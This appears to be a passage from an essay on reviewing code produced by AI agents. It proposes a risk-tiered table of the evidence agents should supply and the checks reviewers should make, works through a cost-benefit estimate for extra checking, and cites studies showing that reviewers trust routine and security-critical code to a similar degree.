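Bappy and colleagues found that engineers trusted routine and security-critical code to a similar degree. Fixed requirements for each level of risk would partly compensate for this. The scale below is a recommendation inferred from these studies and the earlier loss estimates, and nobody seems to have tested it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) still calls for experiments on questions including whether reviewers verify AI output before acting on it.

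| Possible loss | What the agent must supply | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand dollars, easy to undo | A one-sentence purpose and passing tests from the team's own system | Usually nothing |
| Tens or hundreds of thousands | A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and a list of untested cases | Runs the test on both versions and tries one untested case |
| Millions, or harm that nobody can undo | All of that, a case against merging from a separate agent, and a proof or benchmark log where one applies | Writes a verdict first, then checks every objection |

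Suppose checking the evidence takes ten extra minutes, worth about $17, and raises the share of serious defects a reviewer finds from 50% to 60%. If 5% of changes have a serious defect, the check is worth doing when a defect would cost at least $3,400 ($17 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1)). The ten-point gain is a guess. If the gain were only one point, the threshold would be $34,000, and the check would still be worth doing for most changes in the second row and all changes in the third.

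Asking for more evidence can backfire if the agent responds with more prose, since people in Gao and colleagues' study had about 800 words to read and less than three minutes in total. The agent should supply commands, inputs and results, with at most a sentence or two about each. For life-critical software, the applicable safety standard determines the evidence, and a good justification from the agent doesn't remove any of the standard's requirements.
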